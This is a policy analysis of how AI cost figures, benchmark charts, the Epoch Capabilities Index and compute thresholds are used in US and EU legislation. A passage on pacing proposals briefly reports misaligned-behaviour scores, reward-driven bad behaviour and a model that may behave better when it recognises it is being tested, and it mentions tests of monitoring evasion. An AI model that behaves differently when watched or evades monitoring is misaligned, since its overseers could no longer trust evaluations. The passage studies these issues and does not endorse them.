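The cost implied by the Commission's phrase is already somewhat high for newer chips. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed needs about 7 million chip-hours to perform 10^25 FLOP, which costs $14 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $139 million. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less compute than that, so they would cost less.

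On the same assumptions, training xAI's Grok 4 with an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $700 million. If costs grew 2.5 times a year from GPT-4's $78 million, they would reach $660 million in July 2025, when Grok 4 came out. The match is encouraging, but it depends on a compute estimate and an assumed price, and a company that owns its chips would probably have paid less.

Using the amortised method, Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. Extending the cloud trend to December 2026 gives about $2.4 billion. Outsiders can't check either figure without compute estimates for the latest models.

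### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

Much of the alarm about DeepSeek in early 2025 concerned a figure of about $5.6 million for training its V3 model. In its technical report, DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The company said the total excluded earlier research and experiments, so it is the same kind of figure as the AI Index's $78 million for GPT-4.

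The size of the gap between V3 and GPT-4 depends heavily on which GPT-4 figure one chooses:

- The rental cost of the final run gives a ratio of 14 to 1.
- GPT-4's whole development, including staff, gives 25 to 1 or more.
- The purchase price of GPT-4's hardware gives more than 140 to 1.

Only the first is a like-for-like comparison. If DeepSeek used a typical share of its compute for experiments, adding their cost would raise its own figure to about $12 million. Buying 2,000 chips at the A100 system price used above would have cost about $60 million.

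In the House testimony on DeepSeek, Fist used Epoch AI's data to compare V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same basis, as chips running for three months. This comparison was sound, whereas a comparison of headline dollar figures would not have put the two models on the same basis. However, Fist described the $5.6 million as the "cost of computer chips", which could suggest that DeepSeek bought its chips for that amount.

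Fist cited a fourfold yearly fall in costs. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of only about 1.4 of that, and better algorithms account for the rest. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about 28 months before V3 came out. At Fist's rate, costs would have fallen roughly 25-fold in that time, so a 14-fold saving is unsurprising. The comparison understates DeepSeek's achievement, though, because V3 was a better model than GPT-4.

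Fist also complained that Washington's first reaction was "informed only by DeepSeek's analysis of its capabilities", and wanted a government team that could assess foreign models itself. Such a team could have explained within days what the $5.6 million covered.

### The price of using a model

The cost of training a model, which the developer pays before release, is separate from the price customers later pay to use it, usually per million tokens. The 2025 edition of the AI Index reported that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 on one knowledge test had fallen more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024.

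At Fist's rate, the cost of training a model of fixed performance would have fallen about 14-fold over the same 23 months. The cost of training the most compute-intensive models would have risen about fivefold on the trend that Cottier and colleagues found. It is therefore true both that AI is getting cheaper and that it is getting more expensive, but a legislator can make little use of either claim without knowing which cost has changed.

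In other testimony to the House science committee in 2025, Thierer, a technology policy analyst, wrote that DeepSeek's R1 model competed well with American models "at a lower cost". This could mean that R1 was cheaper to train or cheaper to use, since DeepSeek also undercut American companies on price. The $5.6 million figure doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because it covers V3 but not the further training that turned V3 into R1.

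The ambiguity matters for policy. A low training cost suggests that more companies and countries could build such models, which bears on export controls, whereas a low price of use suggests that more people will run the models, even if only a few rich companies can afford to train one.

### SB 1047's $100 million limit

California's SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. In spring 2024, the bill had no dollar threshold. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047*, describes a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a clause covering models that performed about as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024.

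MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that critics worried that many models would soon pass the threshold and that the performance clause could catch smaller ones. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, removed the clause and added a second condition, that the compute must cost more than $100 million. Transformer's *Wiener* quotes him as explaining, "We're not looking to cover startups". The documented reason for the cost condition is to protect small companies, and it doesn't depend on any particular cost chart.

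The bill's method of measuring cost resembles the AI Index's. Developers would use the "average market price of cloud compute" at the start of training, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047* (2024). The AI Index had published its cloud-based estimates two months before that analysis. But legislators could easily have chosen cloud prices without seeing the estimates, because rental prices are public and apply to every developer.

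None of the ten footnotes in the Assembly committee's analysis cites Epoch AI or the AI Index. The committee relied on a blog post from Factorial Funds, an investment firm, for the claim that the most advanced models used about a tenth of 10^26 FLOP. It cited a Twitter leak for GPT-4's training data, with a warning that the details might not be entirely reliable. The blog post may have drawn on a tracker, but nothing in the analysis indicates that the committee knew of one.

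A model could meet one condition but not the other. On the AI Index's figures, Gemini Ultra would have met the dollar condition and GPT-4 would not, but the bill would have covered neither because both used less than 10^26 FLOP. For later models, the dollar condition could have become the harder one to meet. On H100s at 40% of peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs more than $100 million only if the rental price is above $1.44 an hour. The committee noted that the legislature might have to change the dollar limit if prices fell. The bill's annual adjustment for inflation would have raised the limit, making it slightly harder to reach.

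The definition also did not specify which prices to average. An hourly rate without a commitment can be much higher than the rate for a three-year commitment. The bill let the developer make the assessment, provided the assessment was reasonable.

Both sides of the debate were loose with the $100 million:

- A campaign page for the bill, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said that the largest models "cost well over $100 million to train today". Encode Justice, a co-sponsor, told the Assembly committee that models above the compute threshold would cost at least that much "to develop" and did not yet publicly exist.
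- The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter to Wiener, called the limit "largely meaningless" because startups' training costs routinely exceeded it. As evidence, it pointed to startups that had raised more than $100 million. Money raised from investors can pay for several models, as well as salaries and offices, so it says little about the cost of one training run.

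Andreessen Horowitz cited Epoch AI in the same letter, for the number of large models and the growth of compute. The AI Index's chart would have been awkward for the firm's argument about cost, because it put even GPT-4 below the limit. CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, cited the 2024 AI Index in its paper against the bill, but for California's 15.31% share of US AI job postings. People arguing over SB 1047 had easy access to tracker data but didn't use it here on the question of cost.

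The bill initially based its fines on a different measure of cost. In the June version, a developer could be fined up to 10% of what it had spent on the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. That spending would include experiments, which the $100 million test left out. By August, Andreessen Horowitz was describing the fines as percentages of the cost of computing power.

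That month Wiener also amended the bill to exempt from a developer's duties anyone who spent less than $10 million on compute to fine-tune someone else's covered model. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* says the aim was to protect open-source developers. The bill text in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* again uses average cloud prices to calculate the cost. Cottier and colleagues combine fine-tuning with experiments and evaluation, so their estimates are not an obvious source for the $10 million figure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

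### New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators used the same two numbers in 2025. The first version of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *A. 6453*, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model using a larger one or its output.

In an earlier version of the bill, a "large developer" had to have spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million on all of them. The $5 million test could make a difference only for distilled models, because every other frontier model already had to cost more than $100 million. According to Willkie (2025), the version that passed moved the $5 million into the definition of a distilled frontier model. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025)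 gives only the $100 million total in the definition of a large developer.

An earlier revision, which could have mattered more, changed how the bill measured compute cost. The original used average market prices for cloud computing, and the revised text from the New York State Senate specified average "published" prices. Cottier and colleagues found that negotiated prices can be substantially lower than published ones, so the change would tend to raise the calculated cost and bring more models under the law.

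The first draft would also have created better cost data. Developers would have had to report their total compute cost to the attorney general every year, and maximum fines were set at 5% and 15% of that cost. The revision dropped the reporting requirement and set maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million. These match the old maximums for a developer that spent $200 million on compute, but are a fifth of the old maximums for one that spent $1 billion.

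The bill texts give no source for the $5 million or $100 million figures. The $100 million figure and the use of cloud prices match California's SB 1047, so that bill is a more likely model than a tracker's chart, though the match alone doesn't prove it.

Both states then adopted revenue tests. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, to avoid burdening smaller startups. The committee's September analysis, *SB 53*, says the threshold rose to $500 million in response to opposition. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a text that still used compute costs, but National Law Review reports that legislators had agreed to replace them with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* confirms that the amended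 law uses the $500 million figure.

Wiener wanted the $100 million limit to spare small companies. A revenue test does that and is easier to check, because revenue appears in a company's accounts. The limit depends on the cost of compute at average cloud prices, which is hypothetical for any developer that trains on its own chips.

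## Benchmark charts and comparisons with human performance

Lawmakers mostly want to know what a model can do, and benchmark charts show this more directly than figures for compute, cost or revenue. The AI Index's chart comparing models with people is the easiest to quote, because anyone can understand a line labeled "human baseline".

### How the AI Index draws the human line

Some tests are much harder than others, so raw scores on different tests are hard to compare. The AI Index therefore sets the human score on each test to 100%:

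plotted value = best model's score that year ÷ human score × 100%

If people score 80% on a test and the best model scores 84%, a chart that sets the human baseline at 100% shows the model at 105%. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) describes a value of 105% as "5% better than the human baseline", although the difference in this example is 4 percentage points.

Two models at the same height on the chart can have very different error rates. In the example, the model at 105% gets 16% of the questions wrong and people get 20% wrong. If people had scored 95%, a model at 105% would have scored 99.75%, with a twentieth of the human error rate. The highest possible value also depends on the human baseline. A perfect score appears at 125% on the first test and at about 105% on the second, so a line that flattens just above 100% may only mean that the test has no harder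 questions.

The 2025 chart has eight lines, covering subjects from image classification to PhD-level science. Each line shows the best model's score on that test each year, so no single model has to be good at all eight. The AI Index assumes that the scores companies report for their own models are accurate, and a government that reprints the chart relies on the same assumption.

### Who the humans were

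The human baseline on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, is 82.6%. The AI Index calls the questions "expert-level", but the people who answered them were 90 college seniors, three for each of 30 subjects. They could use textbooks but not the internet.

The 82.6% is the middle of three human results published for MMMU. The strongest students scored 88.6% and the weakest 76.2%. OpenAI's o1 scored 78.2% in 2024, which is 95% of the middle result, 88% of the strongest and 103% of the weakest. Whether o1 had passed human performance therefore depends on which of the three results is used as the baseline.

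The human baseline for MATH, a set of competition problems, is 90%. MATH's creators gave 20 of the problems to a handful of university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 (90%), and a student who disliked mathematics solved 8 (40%). The AI Index put the best models 7.9 percentage points above the baseline, which its chart shows as about 109% of the baseline. If the baseline were the second student's score, the same models would be at about 245%.

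One more correct answer from the gold medallist would have raised the baseline by 5 points. Better data would help, but *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* notes that human results are sparse and that researchers collect them inconsistently across difficulty levels.

### From a test to an ability

Summaries of these charts usually turn "models exceed the baseline on this test" into "AI exceeds humans at this ability". Stanford HAI did this in the AI Index itself, writing on the page after the 2025 chart that there were "very few task categories where human ability surpasses AI". The bank MUFG's *Select AI index technical performance benchmarks vs. human performance* (2025), a one-page copy of the chart, more carefully describes AI as surpassing human performance across a wide range of "critical benchmarks", which at least limits the claim to tests.

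Results from two tests in the same edition, neither of which is on the human-baseline chart, contradict the broader claim. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, the best system scored 35.5%, compared with a human standard of 97%. On RE-Bench, which sets research-engineering tasks, the best AI systems scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the AI when both had 32 hours.

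Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* added three lines to the chart and warned that the tests may not capture everything real use requires. It also reported results for reading analog clocks, a task on which people scored 90.1% and the best model only 50.1%. The chart has no line for clock-reading, which would be at 56% of human performance.

The same chapter reports a rise on SWE-bench Verified from about 60% in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025 but does not repeat that these figures are percentages of the human baseline. Its timeline lists raw scores of about 76% for GPT-5.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

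The 2024 figure also conflicts with the previous edition, which reported that AI systems had solved 71.7% of SWE-bench problems that year. A human baseline cannot exceed 100%, so that score would be at least 71.7% of it. The newer chart must use a different result, perhaps because OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024 but not yet released it.

Stanford HAI's figure of "error rates up to 42%" in widely used tests also needs checking before anyone quotes it. The highest rate is for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the chart's axis is labeled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 questions ranked most likely to be faulty that really were. If that is what it means here, the share of faulty questions in the whole test could be far lower.

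### The human line in official reports

The interim International AI Safety Report of May 2024 used a related chart by Douwe Kiela and colleagues, covering vision, speech, language and mathematics. The scale sets human performance at 0 and the first AI result on each test at −100, according to Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, which uses the same researchers' data.

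Suppose the first model scored 40% on a test, people score 80% and today's best model scores 84%. The AI Index would plot today's model at 105%. The Kiela scale would put it at +10, because its 4-point lead over people is 10% of the original 40-point gap. So "+10" does not mean "10% better than humans", and values on the two charts can't be compared directly.

The International AI Safety Report is fairly careful in its wording. In a note added to the January 2025 edition, Bengio wrote that o3 outperformed many, but not all, human experts on some tests. The 2026 edition reports gold-medal performance on Mathematical Olympiad questions but also warns that models still fail at some seemingly simple tasks. A minister's briefing that reduced either account to "AI now beats experts" would leave out important qualifications.

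The White House's January 2026 report on AI and growth avoided the problem in its charts, because none of the nine that credit Epoch AI or the AI Index compares models with people.

### What the 1.7% gap measures

Benchmark charts also compare countries. The 2025 AI Index reported that the best US model led the best Chinese model by 9.26% in January 2024 but by only 1.70% in February 2025. Stanford HAI wrote that the launch of DeepSeek's R1 had raised doubts about US export controls on chips, so the size of the gap matters for policy.

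The figures come from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. In February 2025 the highest-rated US model, from Google, had 1,385 points and the highest-rated Chinese model, from DeepSeek, had 1,362. Dividing the 23-point difference by DeepSeek's score gives the 1.7% gap.

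This percentage has no useful meaning, because the ratings have no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, people's votes would be the same but the gap would fall to 1%. The difference in points does mean something, since it predicts how often people will prefer the leading model:

expected share of votes = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

A lead of 23 points corresponds to 53% of votes, counting a tie as half a vote. The 9.26% gap in January 2024 was roughly 100 points, which corresponds to about 64%. The US lead on Arena therefore shrank a lot, but "1.7%" is a poor way to express the remaining gap.

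The table applies the formula to the AI Index's main comparisons.

| Comparison | AI Index edition | Points | Reported gap | Leader's expected votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China, February 2025 | 2025 | 23 | 1.70% | 53% |
| US and China, February 2025 | 2026 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| US and China, March 2026 | 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |
| Closed and open, May 2023 | 2026 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| Closed and open, August 2024 | 2026 | 7 | 0.5% | 51% |
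| Closed and open, March 2026 | 2026 | 49 | 3.4% | 57% |

The two editions give different gaps for February 2025. The newer one compares DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o1 instead of a Google model, and uses ratings that Arena adjusts for style, such as answer length and formatting. That adjustment probably explains most of the difference. Stanford HAI now describes the gap as "effectively closed", although the same edition shows it growing from 0.4% to 2.7% over the next 13 months.

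An Arena rating also measures users' preferences, which may not be what worries a government. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the platform. At the end of 2024, the US lead was 0.3 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but 8.1 points on MMMU. Small gaps on MMLU are less informative because the best models already get most of the questions right.

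In House testimony on DeepSeek, given the same month the 2025 AI Index came out, Fist measured the gap in time instead and put V3 about eight months behind a comparable American model. That sounds much worse than "1.7% behind", though both figures described the state of Chinese AI that winter.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download. In the 2025 AI Index, the best closed model led the best open one by 1.70%, the same as the US lead over China. The figures match because both compare Google's model, which was American and closed, with DeepSeek's, which was Chinese and open. An official who quotes them as separate findings is therefore counting the same comparison twice.

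By March 2026 the leading closed model was 49 points ahead of the leading open one. The AI Index gives the lead as 3.4% in the text, dividing by the lower score, and as 3.3% in the chapter highlights, dividing by the higher one.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, crediting Epoch AI, puts open-weight models less than a year behind closed models. An analyst calculates such a lag by taking the best open model's score and finding when closed models first reached it.

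The Arena ratings allow a rough check of the claim of "less than a year". The best closed model was rated 1,405 in February 2025 and 1,503 in March 2026, and the best open model's rating of 1,454 is halfway between the two. If closed models improved steadily over those 13 months, they passed 1,454 about six and a half months before March 2026, which fits the claim. The same method puts the best Chinese model about five months behind the best American one.

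"Less than a year" is a more useful figure for policy than 3.4%, because it gives a rough idea of how long a government may have after a capability appears in a closed model before anyone can download a similar one. The estimate could still be wrong in either direction. Epoch AI has some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize more aggressively for benchmarks, in which case the true lag would be longer. Outside comparisons also cover only released models, while the leading companies use stronger ones internally.

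### How quickly FrontierMath aged

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. The mathematician Terence Tao looked at some of the hardest problems and expected that AI would be unable to solve them for at least several years. The 2025 AI Index reported that AI systems solved only 2% of the full set.

Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, to its FrontierMath benchmark in 2025. In January 2026, it wrote that the tier remained "largely unsaturated" and that models had together solved 17 of the 48 private problems. Eight months later, models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, according to the writer Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted 32% by the end of the year.

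The 94% most likely refers to Tiers 1 to 3, the original benchmark, because Epoch AI scores Tier 4 separately. Describing the change as a rise from 35% to 94% would therefore be wrong, especially as the 35% combines every model's successes. Even so, a 2025 government document that used the 2% to show the limits of AI would now badly mislead its readers.

FrontierMath is an extreme case but not the only one. Humanity's Last Exam, an academic test that its creators designed to be hard for AI, had a top score of 8.8% in the 2025 AI Index. Frontier models gained 30 percentage points on it within a year.

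OpenAI commissioned Tier 4 of FrontierMath, so a company whose models are tested on it also paid for it. Epoch AI keeps 20 of the problems as a private holdout set. A much lower score on those 20 than on the rest would suggest that a model's developer had trained it for the test. xAI also paid Epoch AI to evaluate the mathematical abilities of Grok 4, and Google DeepMind paid it to evaluate those of Gemini Deep Think. These arrangements don't make the scores wrong, but an official who calls FrontierMath "independent" should mention them.

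### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores

Models soon score near the maximum on individual benchmarks, which makes long-term comparisons difficult. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by linking many benchmarks together, so it can compare two models that have no benchmark in common. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the index as based on nearly 40 benchmarks.

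The method comes from the statistics of school exams. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which determines how sharply scores rise as capability increases:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 should score 50%, one at 150 should score 73% and one at 160 should score 88%. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and the same slope, the model at 150 should score 27%.

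Epoch AI estimates model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together because neither is known in advance. It rates a benchmark as hard if capable models do badly on it, and a model as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks. Each estimate depends on the other, but enough models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks for Epoch to find the values that fit best.

Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. The scores aren't percentages and have no maximum. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, a research group that tests frontier AI systems. The time horizon is a measure of how long a task a model can complete.

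The scores are less precise than they look. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 126.19, with an interval from 120.78 to 130.06. Each 5-point increase corresponds to a doubling of time horizon, so the interval covers almost a fourfold difference. GPT-4o's score of 128.80 lies inside GPT-4's interval, so the index alone isn't strong evidence that the newer model was better.

Google DeepMind commissioned the paper that developed the ECI's method, and Epoch AI then launched the index independently.

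### A measure for pacing AI

In November 2026 the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) became part of a debate about how to slow AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss and argued for using it as a shared measure. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further to solve problems and follow instructions, so lower is better. Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

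Loss sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't saturate as ordinary benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it before the later stages of training, when some of the risks appear.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures and three objections to a limit based on loss alone. The main objection is that loss doesn't capture what models learn from reinforcement learning. The figures in the table come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

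| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models have the same loss, but the last scores 10.5 points higher than the first. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but a much lower capability score, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Faisal reports that Kaplan concludes a model's loss indicates the least it can probably do, but not the most.

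The two companies' losses are not comparable because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. One reason, according to Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, is that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. A shared limit would need a common test set and unit.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. To lower a capability score, a company would have to make its product worse or misreport the results, which auditors would be more likely to catch.

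The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach bad behavior. As evidence, Kaplan cited misaligned behavior scores for four recent Claude models, which fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan rightly called this preliminary, since Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested and may have behaved better because of that.

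Comparing losses with capability scores gives strong evidence against relying on loss alone. Kaplan doesn't propose relying on the ECI alone either. Anthropic's plan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score such as the ECI, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators embedded in the companies would check the results.

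Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) agree in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies could game a limit on loss and that the limit doesn't cover later training. They still support it because they think a flawed first standard could be improved and would give people more time.

### Problems with a capability trigger

The capability scores in Kaplan's argument come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so outsiders can't reproduce the scores or compare them directly with public ECI values. Anthropic also tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones, as 机器之心 notes. A law that set a limit of, say, 180 would need to specify whose index applies and how to run the model.

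A legal limit based on a score in Epoch AI's index would also need to specify the date of the score. Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody tests it again. Epoch AI may also change which two models set the scale. A developer could therefore comply with the limit one month and exceed it the next without changing its model. Legislators could avoid this by tying the limit to one version of the index, but the benchmarks in that version would go out of date.

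Specialized models are a more serious problem. Epoch AI warns that they may get low ECI scores despite being very capable in their field. A model that was good at designing pathogens but mediocre at everything else could score well below a limit based on general capability.

Under a capability limit, researchers may also keep finding better methods that they can't use in stronger models, so a company that later breaks the limit could catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues raise this problem for limits on loss and think it would be somewhat worse for a limit on general capabilities, because a loss limit still allows improvements in later training.

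Loss and capability scores could also give regulators different signals about the speed of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The ECI did not speed up by a similar amount, according to 机器之心's account of the analysis. Regulators would have missed the acceleration if they had watched only the ECI, and might have overestimated what it meant for users if they had watched only loss.

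At least one proposal already ties a safety commitment to a specific score. The LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) suggests that companies commit a quarter of their compute to safety once models reach 205 ECI points. It puts GPT-6 Astra at 169 and assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, which the author admits is heavily simplified. On that assumption, the commitment would take effect only when models were nearly 150 times as dangerous as GPT-6 Astra.

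California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act identify frontier models by compute rather than by a capability score. The performance clause that Senator Wiener removed from SB 1047 came closer to a capability trigger. Critics had objected that the clause could cover smaller models, and a capability score would do so by design because it ignores a model's size. Compute has the practical advantage that a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas nobody can give a model an ECI score until it exists.

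## Compute thresholds in the European Union

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a shortcut to a broader test of a model's capabilities. Epoch AI's data appears in the study that recommended raising the threshold, in the main forecasts of how many models will exceed it, and in counts that a compliance news site badly misreported.

### How Article 51 works

A model can enter the systemic-risk category in two ways. The first is by having "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The 10^25 presumption applies to this route. The second is by a Commission decision that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, even if it took less compute. The Commission can make this decision on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

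In House testimony, Fist compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek's V3, which performed about equally well. Epoch AI's estimate puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training compute well above the threshold, while Fist's chip counts put V3's well below it. The presumption would therefore cover only Claude, and the Commission would have to designate V3 itself to give DeepSeek the same duties as Anthropic.

A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue under Article 52(2) that the model poses no systemic risk. Erben and colleagues note that this will be hard for a provider that notifies the Commission before training starts, because there is no model to test yet. The provider could only compare its plans with existing models.

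The legal definition of high-impact capabilities depends on what the most advanced models can do, but the 10^25 threshold doesn't adjust automatically. As the best models improve, a model just above the threshold falls further behind them, and the presumption that it has high-impact capabilities becomes less accurate. Article 51(3) therefore requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, objects.

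### Why the figure is 10^25

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. According to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's timeline of the law, Parliament and the Council added one and reached final agreement in December 2023.

Erben and colleagues write that the figure was "likely established to capture" models as capable as the most advanced at the time of drafting. Although they were writing for the Commission's science service, with input from the AI Office, they presented this reason as an inference.

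This inference is consistent with Epoch AI's estimates, which put 33 models at 10^25 FLOP or more. Developers had announced only four of them by the time of the deal: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not have covered any of these four models.

Epoch AI's data plausibly determined the threshold. Anyone who wanted to set it just below GPT-4's training compute needed an outside estimate of that compute. Epoch AI had one, and the British government's Bletchley paper had included GPT-4 in its chart of Epoch data about six weeks before the deal.

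But negotiators could have reached 10^25 without Epoch AI:

- Erben and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Patel and Wong that GPT-4's training took about 25,000 A100 chips. Running for 90 days at a third of their peak speed, these would perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate.
- Inflection, an American AI company, gave the figure of 10^25 FLOP itself when it announced Inflection-2.
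- President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so there was a precedent for using a round power of ten.

The timing of the official technical work doesn't show whether Epoch AI influenced the Act's compute threshold. The Joint Research Centre had advised on the Act since 2020, but it began its internal study of the chapter on general-purpose AI only after the December 2023 agreement. Its reported consultations with Epoch AI date from 2024.

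Epoch AI's estimate was therefore available and fits the number, but that doesn't show that anyone in the negotiations relied on it.

### What the threshold study recommends

Erben and colleagues see the threshold as a way to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than every model above some fixed level of ability. They propose raising it to 10^26 FLOP to leave out older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

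They also acknowledge reasons to lower the threshold. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so over time more capable models fall below a fixed threshold. But society may learn to cope with a capability that once seemed dangerous, and regulators have limited capacity, both of which favour a higher threshold.

One proposal is to review the threshold twice a year. If frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, it roughly doubles between reviews, so each new threshold would need to allow for that growth. Regulators could also publish a projected range in advance, because a training run may take two to six months and developers shouldn't discover halfway through that the rules have changed.

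An automatic rule, such as setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run, could replace some of these reviews. The threshold would keep up with the frontier, but developers couldn't be sure where it would be next year, and a leading company could try to influence it by choosing what to disclose. Erben and colleagues prefer a permanent expert body that monitors the field continuously.

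Their rules for counting compute could decide whether a model near the line is covered. In general, they would count all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters of the finished model. Some of the results are debatable:

- If a developer merged ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one, the total would be 10^25, the compute of the largest, rather than 10^26. They concede that a developer could hide compute this way but have seen no evidence of it.
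- Generating reusable synthetic training data would not count under their main principle. However, Recital 111 of the Act, part of its explanatory preamble, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that do count.
- Safety training would count, because it is hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest treating the provider as knowing this once it has committed the chips for the main training run. They give three inconsistent estimates of when that happens: a few days to two weeks, one to three weeks, and three to four weeks before training. The discrepancy has little effect on testing because regulators can't evaluate the model until training ends months later.

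One proposal for checking what providers declare is to ask for both an operation count and a hardware-based estimate, and to investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. The second check could expose false reports, but it would also flag honest companies with very efficient methods.

### Forecasts of the number of models

The study's forecast of 25 to 2,007 models covers three dates, August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Because the count is cumulative, the 25 is presumably the forecast for August 2025 and the 2,007 the forecast for August 2026.

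The low end was out of date almost immediately. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reported about 30 such models in April 2025, and Epoch AI's list of 33 includes none released after that spring. The high end is hard to believe because the count would have had to grow about 60-fold in 15 months, with the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list releasing an average of 167 models each. New developers could have joined them, but training runs costing roughly $14 million or more each would have made that difficult.

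Kumar and Manning forecast a much narrower range for a later date. They estimate that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Even their upper figure is less than a sixth of the threshold study's upper figure for a date more than two years earlier.

The forecast is narrower partly because it starts from a projection of the total computing power available for AI. Historical data from Epoch AI suggests that this total grows 6.3 times a year, and a separate analysis gives 3.4. The forecast gives the second figure three times the weight of the first, which produces growth of about 4.1 times a year. It then assumes that developers use 40% of this compute to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years.

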